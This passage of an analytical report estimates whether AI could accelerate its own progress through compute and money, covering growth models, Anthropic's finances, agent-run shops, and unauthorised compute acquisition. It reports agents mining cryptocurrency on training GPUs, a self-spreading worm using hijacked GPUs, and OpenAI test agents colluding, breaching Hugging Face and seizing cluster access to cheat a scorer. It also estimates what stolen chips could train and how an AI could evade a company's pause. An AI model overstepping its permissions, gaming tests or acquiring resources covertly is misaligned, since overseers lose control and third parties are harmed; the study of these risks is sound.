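growth rate of A = δ · C^0.4 · A^(−0.1)

If the developer doubles its compute once, growth becomes 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 times as fast, but it still slows as efficiency rises. After efficiency has doubled four times, the growth rate is back where it started, because 2^0.4 × 16^(−0.1) = 1.

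Now suppose that compute grows at a steady rate g for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The growth rate of A is constant when the two terms on the right cancel out:

0.4 · g − 0.1 · (growth rate of A) = 0

growth rate of A = 4g

Efficiency growth speeds up to 4g if it starts below that rate and slows to 4g if it starts above it. Steady purchases can therefore sustain rapid progress indefinitely without any acceleration. The general multiplier is r/(1 − r), which is very sensitive to r when r is near 1. It is 1 when r is 0.5 and 9 when r is 0.9, so a modest error in r greatly changes the predicted rate of progress for a given growth in compute.

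Finally, suppose that compute grows because the AI is improving. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency brings in φ (phi) per cent more compute, so C is proportional to A^φ. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(0.4φ − 0.1)

The exponent is positive, and growth accelerates, when φ is larger than 0.25. With a first doubling of 12 months, the next ones take:

| Compute | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
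|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Doubled once at the start | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| φ = 0.25 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| φ = 0.5 | 12 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| φ = 1 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

The substitution assumes that the whole stock of compute responds at once, but chips accumulate over time. If new purchases are proportional to revenue, and revenue rises by φ per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, improvement accelerates when the larger root of z² − 0.9z − 0.4φ = 0 exceeds 1. This happens exactly when φ exceeds 0.25. The delay makes the acceleration slower to appear but doesn't change the threshold.

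The threshold of 0.25 is low because r is already close to 1 in this example, so compute has to make up only a small shortfall. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, r would be 0.5, and each 1 per cent gain in efficiency would have to bring 1 per cent more compute.

### The condition with all the loops

The worked example has AI doing all the research. For the present mixture of people and AI, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three parts. The core loop is the software loop inside the cluster. The indirect economic loops run from capability to revenue, from revenue to more training compute and data, and from there back to capability, without any new algorithm. In the direct economic loops, revenue pays for experimental and inference compute, which speeds up the search for algorithms. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

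core + indirect + direct > 1

where

core = a · b / (1 − s)

indirect = y · (t + d)

direct = b · y · (x + n) / (1 − s)

Each letter is an elasticity:

| Letter | Percentage change in | for a 1 per cent rise in |
|---|---|---|
| a | flow of new algorithmic improvements | AI capability |
| b | AI capability | algorithmic efficiency |
| s | flow of new algorithmic improvements | algorithmic efficiency, directly |
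| y | revenue | AI capability |
| t, d | AI capability | training compute, data |
| x, n | flow of new algorithmic improvements | experimental compute, inference compute |

If capability brings in no revenue, y is zero and only the core loop is left. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, but acceleration required 15 per cent. The ratio puts the core loop at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4 needed for acceleration. This estimate uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey, the core loop is only 0.14 to 0.28, and the economic loops would have to supply 0.7 to 0.9.

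Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the economic loops to future work, but their other figures allow a rough check. On the scale they use, a 1 per cent rise in training compute raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. For training compute alone to supply 0.4, y has to be about 0.06, which means that each point on the index must raise revenue by about 6 per cent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that compounds to a little under threefold. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, roughly the same period. If better models caused a bit more than a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, training compute alone would already supply the 0.4.

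There are good reasons to distrust this surprising result. A developer's revenue depends both on how good its models are and on how they compare with its rivals' models. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but rose by only 47 per cent in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Both companies' models were improving throughout. When customers move from one developer to another, the first can buy less compute and the second can buy more, so the loop is weaker for the industry as a whole than for the leading company. Anthropic is also unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies' revenue typically triples each year.

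The loop looks even weaker if y measures the effect of AI on the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. An AI developer can grow very fast by taking a larger share of other companies' spending, but once that share is large, the developer can grow only as fast as the economy.

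The formula holds only if neither past discoveries alone (s is below 1) nor the indirect loops alone are enough to cause acceleration. Purchases of compute and data must also rise in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's research compute rose about fivefold in a year when its revenue rose fourteenfold, which seems to contradict this. But one year is too short to tell, because a stock that accumulates in proportion to revenue always lags behind when revenue jumps. Cunningham and colleagues also assume, when they apply the model to a single firm, that its purchases don't push up the price of chips.

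Meeting the condition does not determine how quickly the pace increases. In the worked example, a φ of 0.375 is well above the threshold. But if the first doubling took 12 months, the pace would take about 26 years and 66 doublings to become ten times as fast, and some physical limit would surely have been reached by then. With a φ of 1, it would take under five years. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the core loop partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

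### How quickly money becomes compute

Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If a new model raises revenue and the company orders more hardware as a result, that hardware may take a year or more to come online, and training the next model takes months after that. One cycle of this loop could easily take two years, compared with a few months for the software loop. Developers shorten the wait by ordering hardware based on expected revenue. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By early November, according to CNN Chile, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute.

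Capacity ordered early can still take years to arrive. About $69.8 billion of that total falls due within a year of September, and about half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a July 2026 filing by the operator TeraWulf that includes a Kentucky data-centre lease of about 401 megawatts, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028. Tom's Hardware lists further capacity on Google's chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. More revenue in 2026 therefore does little for research that year unless the developer can find existing hardware.

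In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts. The company told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than its multiyear deals and was a main cause of its operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). These contracts made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, so the jump in spending overstates the increase in computing. Anthropic paid this premium while holding over $130 billion, which is the clearest evidence that it was short of machines rather than money.

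Some of the existing hardware belongs to competitors. Anthropic's largest source of Nvidia chips is SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, under a contract worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has been multiplying by about 3.3 each year. Anthropic's spending on compute in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. One company can outpace the growth of the world's stock for a few years, but the industry as a whole can't.

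Rising prices weaken the loop. If the price of compute rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the amount developers buy, a budget that is 1 per cent larger buys only about 0.5 per cent more compute. In the worked example, budgets would then have to grow by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, instead of 0.25 per cent. A single small buyer might hardly affect the price, but several developers ordering at the same time in response to the same advances will.

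A shortage of one component can slow research more than a general rise in price. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a server and its price doubles, the same budget buys 17 per cent fewer servers, and research in the worked example slows by about 7 per cent. But if memory makers can supply only half of what the servers need, the developer gets half the servers whatever it offers to pay, and research slows by 24 per cent. A shortage of electricity, or of sites with permission to build, has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. A developer can bid for a share of the existing supply, or pay for new supply that arrives years later.

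Investors' willingness to keep funding the company is another limit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), but many of its suppliers will charge for capacity whether or not Anthropic uses it. If customers cut back, the company would have to pay for chips out of shrinking revenue and would have less money to buy more compute.

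Market evidence was mixed in late 2026. Shares in three companies that rent out AI computing power fell by more than 30 per cent in October, NDTV Profit reported. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). But in November, orders for its shares reached nearly seven times the supply, and its valuation returned to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading. A lack of finance did not hold Anthropic back that autumn, but it could soon do so, because spending on compute can't keep growing at this rate. A compute bill of $40 billion a year that tripled every year would pass $3 trillion after four years, which is more than any group of investors has ever put into one company. Falling compute prices would ease this limit but not remove it.

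### Investment with perfect foresight

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines many of these forces. In it, investment pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research into better hardware and software. These produce effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks that people do, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

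In GATE, an imaginary social planner, rather than individual companies, decides how much the whole economy invests. The planner aims to maximise the present value of what a typical household consumes over time. In the standard version, it also has perfect foresight. It knows how much compute will automate which share of tasks, and it will start building long before the automation pays if the eventual gain is large enough. It never has to persuade a lender, and it never orders too little compute by mistake and then pays a premium for short-term capacity.

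The planner still pays extra to expand quickly, because GATE includes adjustment costs on compute and other capital. For example, if a builder can complete ten data centres in five years at the normal price, completing them in one year might take overtime, rushed orders and less experienced crews, which would raise the total cost. The planner therefore spreads out its investment even when it knows exactly what it wants. The price Anthropic paid for short-term compute is a small real example of such a cost.

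Two optional features make the model's planner behave more like actual investors. The first makes the planner uncertain how much compute automation will take and has it revise its beliefs as results come in, which Epoch AI expects to moderate investment. The second is a "myopic" planner that ignores some of the benefits research brings to others and so invests too little. GATE describes what a well-coordinated economy could do under its assumptions. An actual economy, with rival companies and nervous lenders, would probably add compute more slowly. It could also build too much, if several developers each order enough capacity to serve the same customers. Epoch AI leaves such questions of market structure for later work. The model also omits the supply of data, which could stop capability from rising however much compute the planner buys.

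### If the AI chose what to buy

A planner with perfect foresight also provides a useful upper limit on how well an AI system could manage a developer's budget. Better judgement would bring the developer's spending closer to the planner's, but the adjustment costs would remain.

An AI has little room to reinvest more than people already do. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the year after September, which is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If an AI had taken over Anthropic's computers in the first half of 2026 and moved all of them to research, including those serving customers, research compute would have risen by about half. In the worked example, that increase makes progress 18 per cent faster, but the gain would happen only once, and the company would have lost nearly all its income.

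Raising the share of revenue spent on compute also gives a one-off speed-up. Going from 50 to 100 per cent, for example, doubles the compute that a given revenue can buy. To turn a loop that fades into one that accelerates, the share would have to keep rising as the AI improved, and it can exceed 100 per cent only for as long as lenders are willing to cover the difference.

An AI might do better at choosing what to buy and when. Faster decisions would help little, because hardware would still take a year to arrive even if the contract took three weeks less to negotiate. Better forecasting is more promising. If short-term compute costs 50 per cent more than long-term compute (the filing discloses only that the difference is significant), a buyer who had foreseen the demand of summer 2026 could have had about 20 per cent more compute that quarter for the same money. In the worked example, that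 would make research about 8 per cent faster. Anthropic already manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them to whatever use it finds most productive, so an AI would be improving on an already sensible policy.

The difference would be larger if people chose to stop. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would pace its training and take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, Hindustan Times reported. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If it did slow down, its research compute might stay flat for months while its revenue kept rising. An AI with authority over the budget and no commitment to the pause could keep buying compute and training until somebody noticed the purchases, and so make progress that the company had decided to forgo.

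## Agents that are given money to manage

An AI system with authority over a developer's budget would need to be good at managing money. The best evidence on this comes from much smaller businesses, most of which Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, set up or helped to run. (An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one.)

### The shop in Anthropic's office

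In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, which the company called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

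Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost money. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who soon found that they could talk it into discounts. After one asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, Claudius bought a large stock of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since 99 per cent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is the most worrying failure for a feedback loop, because an agent can't build on lessons it doesn't retain.

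The shop did much better later that year, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes this second phase, which used newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools, and added branches in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

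Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason for caution about having one AI check another's spending.

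People still corrected mistakes throughout the second phase. Claudius could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. Staff also stopped both agents from agreeing to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, and told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security guard, let alone at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters got another machine to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

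Anthropic blames many of these problems on training that makes models eager to help. More suitable training might well fix that. But an agent with a large budget would also face people who are much more skilled than journalists at getting money out of it.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation, so it needs no people to stock shelves and can test different models under the same conditions. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, the agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers are hostile, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

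In a test published in August 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models soon began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

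Nearby competitors change how much a machine earns, so this result may not be comparable with scores from the standard test. Real competitors who agreed on a minimum price could also face prosecution, so a real business couldn't rely on this income. Still, Opus 5 kept a simulated business solvent for a year without human help, while Sonnet 3.7 failed to make a profit selling goods from a fridge for a month, even with people helping.

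### A real shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the logo, chose the stock and hired two employees. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call in one of the employees at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

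KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Rent accounts for about half of that.

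After five months, the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Some of the $40,000 paid for decoration and stock, so it isn't all a trading loss. But an SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of the AI tokens used to run it, and that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. One employee told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

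Luna's trouble with staff shows how an agent can lose track of its work over several months. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. People reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that such agents find it hard to act without a direct prompt. This is a serious handicap in a business whose main problem is a lack of customers.

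Andon Labs' second business, a café in Stockholm, has also had a mixed record. Its agent, Mona, negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and was responsible for the finances from the first day, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, as Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

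### Which skills the tests measure

To speed up AI research with its own money, an agent would have to earn a profit, spend it on whatever was limiting the research, and do both for months without people correcting its mistakes.

| Test | Earning a profit | Spending on AI research | Months without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Yes | No | No, people checked purchases |
| Vending-Bench 2 | In simulation | No | In simulation |
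| Andon Market | Yes | No | No, people approved decisions |

None of these tests measures whether an agent can spend money well on AI research. Someone buying for AI research has to judge whether chips, data or staff are the bottleneck, whether a supplier will deliver on time, and whether it is worth waiting six months for a cheaper offer. A shopkeeper learns within days whether an item has sold, but the results of these purchases may take a year to appear, and by then the bottleneck may be something else.

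The real businesses are also a poor measure of the most an agent could earn, because even a perfect manager can't make much from an office fridge. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven real machines by August 2025, with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon Market's founders never expected it to make much money either. They opened it to find out where agents fail.

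### What the profit would buy

The best annual result in these tests is Opus 5's $11,182, which was simulated money and includes whatever the agent started with. If it were all real profit, it would rent one powerful AI chip for about 3,700 hours, or five months, at an assumed round figure of $3 an hour. Actual rental prices depend on the chip and the contract.

Anthropic's research compute bill for the first half of 2026 was at least $5.9 billion. At the same price, that would pay for about 450,000 chips running continuously for those six months. The agent's profit for the year would cover 30 seconds of that use.

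At its first-half rate, Anthropic spends about a million times $11,182 on research compute in a year, whatever the price of a chip-hour. An agent that earned a hundred times as much would add only 0.01 per cent to that spending. In the worked example where growth rises with compute to the power of 0.4, that would make research 0.004 per cent faster.

Andon Market's agent slows research because it doesn't earn enough to pay for the compute it uses. Its owner would speed up research by switching it off and giving its chips to researchers.

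### Whether delegation would matter anyway

The best argument for delegation is based on what agents could do once they are competent, rather than on these tests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, expects companies with many computers and few employees to form a "machine economy" inside the human one. They would trade more and more with each other, and AI systems might eventually run some of them without people. Such companies could make decisions in seconds and negotiate all night.

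Speed matters because profits compound. A trader who makes 5 per cent each time it sells its stock, reinvests everything and sells the stock once a month multiplies its capital by 1.8 in a year. An agent that made the same margin but sold its stock every week would multiply its capital by 12.6. It could also copy itself. A person with one successful shop has to find and train a manager for the next one, whereas a developer can start another thousand agents as soon as it has the chips to run them. About a million businesses as profitable as Opus 5's would pay for Anthropic's research compute.

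A million vending machines would need many more customers, though. The weekly trader's capital stops growing once the trader has bought everything it can resell at that margin, and competitors with similar agents will lower the margin before then. Agents that found new products or served customers whom nobody else could serve profitably would have more room to grow. A developer whose agents were well ahead of its competitors' might earn high returns for a while, as any company with a large technical lead can. The argument is much stronger for inventive agents than for agents that only trade faster, but nobody has yet tested whether an agent can invent a profitable business and then expand it.

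The law is another obstacle, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't sign a lease, employ anyone or open a bank account in its own name. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease and helped with its permits. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employs the staff. This is a serious obstacle for an AI acting alone, but it hardly matters if the AI's owner is willing to let it act through a company. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a service that gives agents access to email, phones and banking so that other people can have agents run their businesses. Clark, in *Into the mist*, wonders what would happen if agents had a cryptocurrency to trade with each other, or paid people to do tasks for them. A cryptocurrency might let agents do without a bank, but a data-centre operator would still want a customer it could sue.

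Owners may also want the profit for other things. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's margin covers rent, operating costs and "hopefully profit", and a shopkeeper who hired such an agent would presumably keep that profit. The shop probably contributes more to AI development by paying for its tokens, which is the ordinary loop through developers' revenue. If a developer owned the business, it could spend all of the profit on research, but that would have done little for Anthropic in late 2026, when it was short of chips rather than money. A smaller developer that couldn't raise capital would gain more from a profitable agent, because it might be short of money.

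### Letting AI choose the experiments

A developer could instead let AI decide which experiments to run on compute the developer already has. Simple versions of this are old. Clark gives the example of neural architecture search, in which software chooses which variations of a model to try.

Software could choose among research ideas by running something like a knockout tournament. If researchers have 64 ideas and a proper test of each takes 32 units of compute, testing them all takes 2,048 units. The software could instead give every idea one unit, drop the worse half, give each of the remaining 32 two units, and so on. Each round uses 64 units, so after six rounds and 384 units the last two ideas have had a full test, with less than a fifth of the compute needed to test every idea fully. This works only if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, which is still an open question.

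Agents built on language models can also come up with the ideas and change course based on the results. Clark describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a researcher gave a team of agents a research direction on how to supervise AI systems. Working on their own, the agents found techniques that beat a baseline designed by Anthropic. The experiment was small, and the techniques have not yet carried over to a model that customers use. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can improve small language models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts had trained.

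People set the goal in both cases. Anthropic reported that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, which suggests that agents now choose many individual runs. The report doesn't cover who divides the chips between teams, the decision that would resemble managing a budget.

Choosing experiments better makes a cluster more productive without enlarging it. Suppose a quarter of a developer's experimental compute goes to experiments that an ideal manager would have skipped. Moving that quarter to useful work would give the developer a third more useful compute, as if the cluster were a third larger, but the developer can do this only once. In the worked example, research would become about 12 per cent faster. By contrast, a developer can keep adding compute by buying chips for as long as they are available. If each new model chose experiments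 better than the last, the gains would continue, but they would already count as part of the software loop.

Choosing experiments is still a much more valuable job for an AI than running a shop. At the first-half rate, 1 per cent of Anthropic's research compute costs about $118 million a year, as much as about 10,500 of the simulated vending businesses would earn. Mistakes in choosing experiments would also be much harder to notice. Clark points out that models in training sometimes learn that cheating is the best way to pass a test. An AI that had to show quick progress could favour experiments whose results are easy to score, and its managers might not find out until a much larger training run produced disappointing results.

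## Computing power taken without permission

An AI system without a budget could take computing power instead of buying it. Stolen chips are already installed, so a system that gains access can use them within minutes, while much of the capacity Anthropic orders takes a year or more to arrive. People also clearly would not have given the system these chips otherwise. It is harder to determine how much compute a system could get this way, how long it could keep it, and whether the compute would help with AI research.

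### Incidents and experiments

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. They report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that a firewall alerted them to suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was running code. The researchers found that the agent had, among other things, used some of the project's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no request for this, and the tasks didn't require it.

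Those GPUs were there to train the model, so the mining took compute away from the agent's own improvement. The researchers don't report the number of chips or the amount mined. A system that used mined currency to rent more chips would have a feedback loop, but the researchers describe only the mining.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a prototype worm used stolen computing power to obtain more. A worm is software that copies itself from one machine to another, and this one, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and other institutions, uses a language model to decide how. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 hosts with common security flaws. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 hosts per run. The model is small enough to run on a single GPU. When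 the worm reached a machine with a suitable GPU, it started another copy of the model there, which could also do the reasoning for copies of the worm on weaker machines.

In an average run, the longest chain of copies was about five generations. If every generation had grown by the same factor, each copy would have made about 1.5 new ones, which is above the threshold of 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. But the worm used its GPUs to run the same model in more places, not to train a better one. It did exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading the published advisories. This extended what a fixed model could do, although people had written the software that made it possible.

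The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved far more capable models. The company was testing how well they could exploit flaws in software, and each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

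The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so this work did not raise their scores.

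The agents got computing power for purposes nobody had approved. OpenAI reports that the message board let them pool computing power from separate test runs, and that some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. They also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The amount of AI computing was small by OpenAI's standards. If each of the 1,200 agents used ten million tokens, the total would be 12 billion, which OpenAI could generate in under two minutes by Chan and colleagues' estimate of its capacity.

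OpenAI's account describes no attempt to use any of this to train a better model. The closest thing to self-improvement happened earlier, during the company's own training. One run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for ways to cheat, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this may have reinforced the behaviour. So unauthorised access did affect a later model, but it probably made that model more persistent at cheating rather than better at research. The incident also slowed OpenAI, which paused some training, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and reported significant delays to its research.

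None of these systems is known to have improved itself with the computing power it took. The evidence on the OpenAI agents is less reliable than its precise numbers make it seem. Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Why a system would seek compute

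The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would let it search more moves, and more money would buy more computing power. Being switched off would stop it from playing. Unless its designers took precautions, he argued, the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself, even though nobody had given it those goals. Almost any other goal would lead to similar behaviour, because resources are useful for almost anything.

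Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for agents that always choose optimally in environments with certain symmetries. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow got a weaker result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked how a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random, and found some bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but none towards acquiring resources in general.

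A simpler objection is that an agent that takes resources risks being caught. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task on the chips it has. Extra chips would raise this to 95 per cent, but there is a one in ten chance that the owner notices the theft and ends the run. Stealing then lowers the chance of success to 85.5 per cent, so an agent that cared only about the task would leave the chips alone. But if the task is impossible by legitimate means, an agent that expects to fail does not reduce its chance of success by risking being caught. This fits what happened at OpenAI. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

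Omohundro's argument also assumes that a system pursues a goal consistently and plans for it. Training may reward a habit in current models whether or not the habit serves a larger purpose. The Alibaba researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect", but by their account it didn't help with the tasks, so it is a poor example of acquiring resources as a means to an end. A better example is the OpenAI agents, some of which stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group later. Models can apparently learn to seek resources, and how often they do seems to depend heavily on their training and on whether they have an acceptable way to give up on a task.

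### Agents without an owner

In 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an early attempt to estimate how much AI agents could do without an owner. Such agents would first need a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model). They would then need an income, chips to run on, and a way to avoid being shut down. METR considered agents that earned money through online fraud, bought or rented chips through front companies, and spread themselves over many hidden sites. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale.

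The conclusion was about what sufficiently capable agents could do, and no model of 2024 was close. The conclusion also depends on every step working at once. Fraud may be hard to stop, but large purchases of chips are easier to control because relatively few companies sell them, and they can ask who is buying. If a group of agents nevertheless took in $100 million a year and spent it all on chips at $3 an hour, it could keep about 3,800 running. At its rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends more than a hundred times as much on research compute.

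The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the necessary skills separately. Its RepliBench evaluation has 86 tasks on obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The original study tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts of the process. They could rent servers from cloud companies, for example, but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require and with setting up copies that would last.

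By the third quarter of 2025, AISI had found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), adds that the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI designed the evaluation so that failure is good evidence that a model can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes every task could replicate from start to finish.

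The worm avoids two of the obstacles. It runs a model whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't need to steal them, and it uses other people's machines without paying, so nobody asks for identification. Staying on those machines is still a problem. The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and a week on a test network can't show how long it would survive once administrators started looking for it.

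### What 10,000 chips could train

Suppose that an AI system somehow gained control of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training. An H100 can do nearly 10^15 operations a second in theory. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so 4×10^14 is a more realistic rate. Together the 10,000 chips would do 4×10^18 operations a second. A training run of 5×10^26 operations, a round figure for the largest runs of 2025, would take

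5×10^26 ÷ 4×10^18 = 1.25×10^8 seconds

or about four years.

| H100-class chips | Time for 5×10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 5 months |
| 450,000 | 1 month |

The first row is roughly what the worm would have had if every machine it reached had contained an H100, which is far more than it got. The last row is the number of chips Anthropic's research spending would pay for at $3 an hour.

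A four-year training run would not be worth starting, because algorithms improve in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the system can use other people's discoveries, it would do better to wait 16 months and then train for 11, finishing after 27 months instead of 48. But the largest legitimate runs have been growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, by then they would be more than 20 times as large as the run the system was trying to match.

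A system could also start from existing weights and train them further. If this took one per cent of the full run's compute, 10,000 chips would need two weeks. This is a much more plausible route to self-improvement than training from scratch, as long as the chips are close together.

### Training on scattered machines

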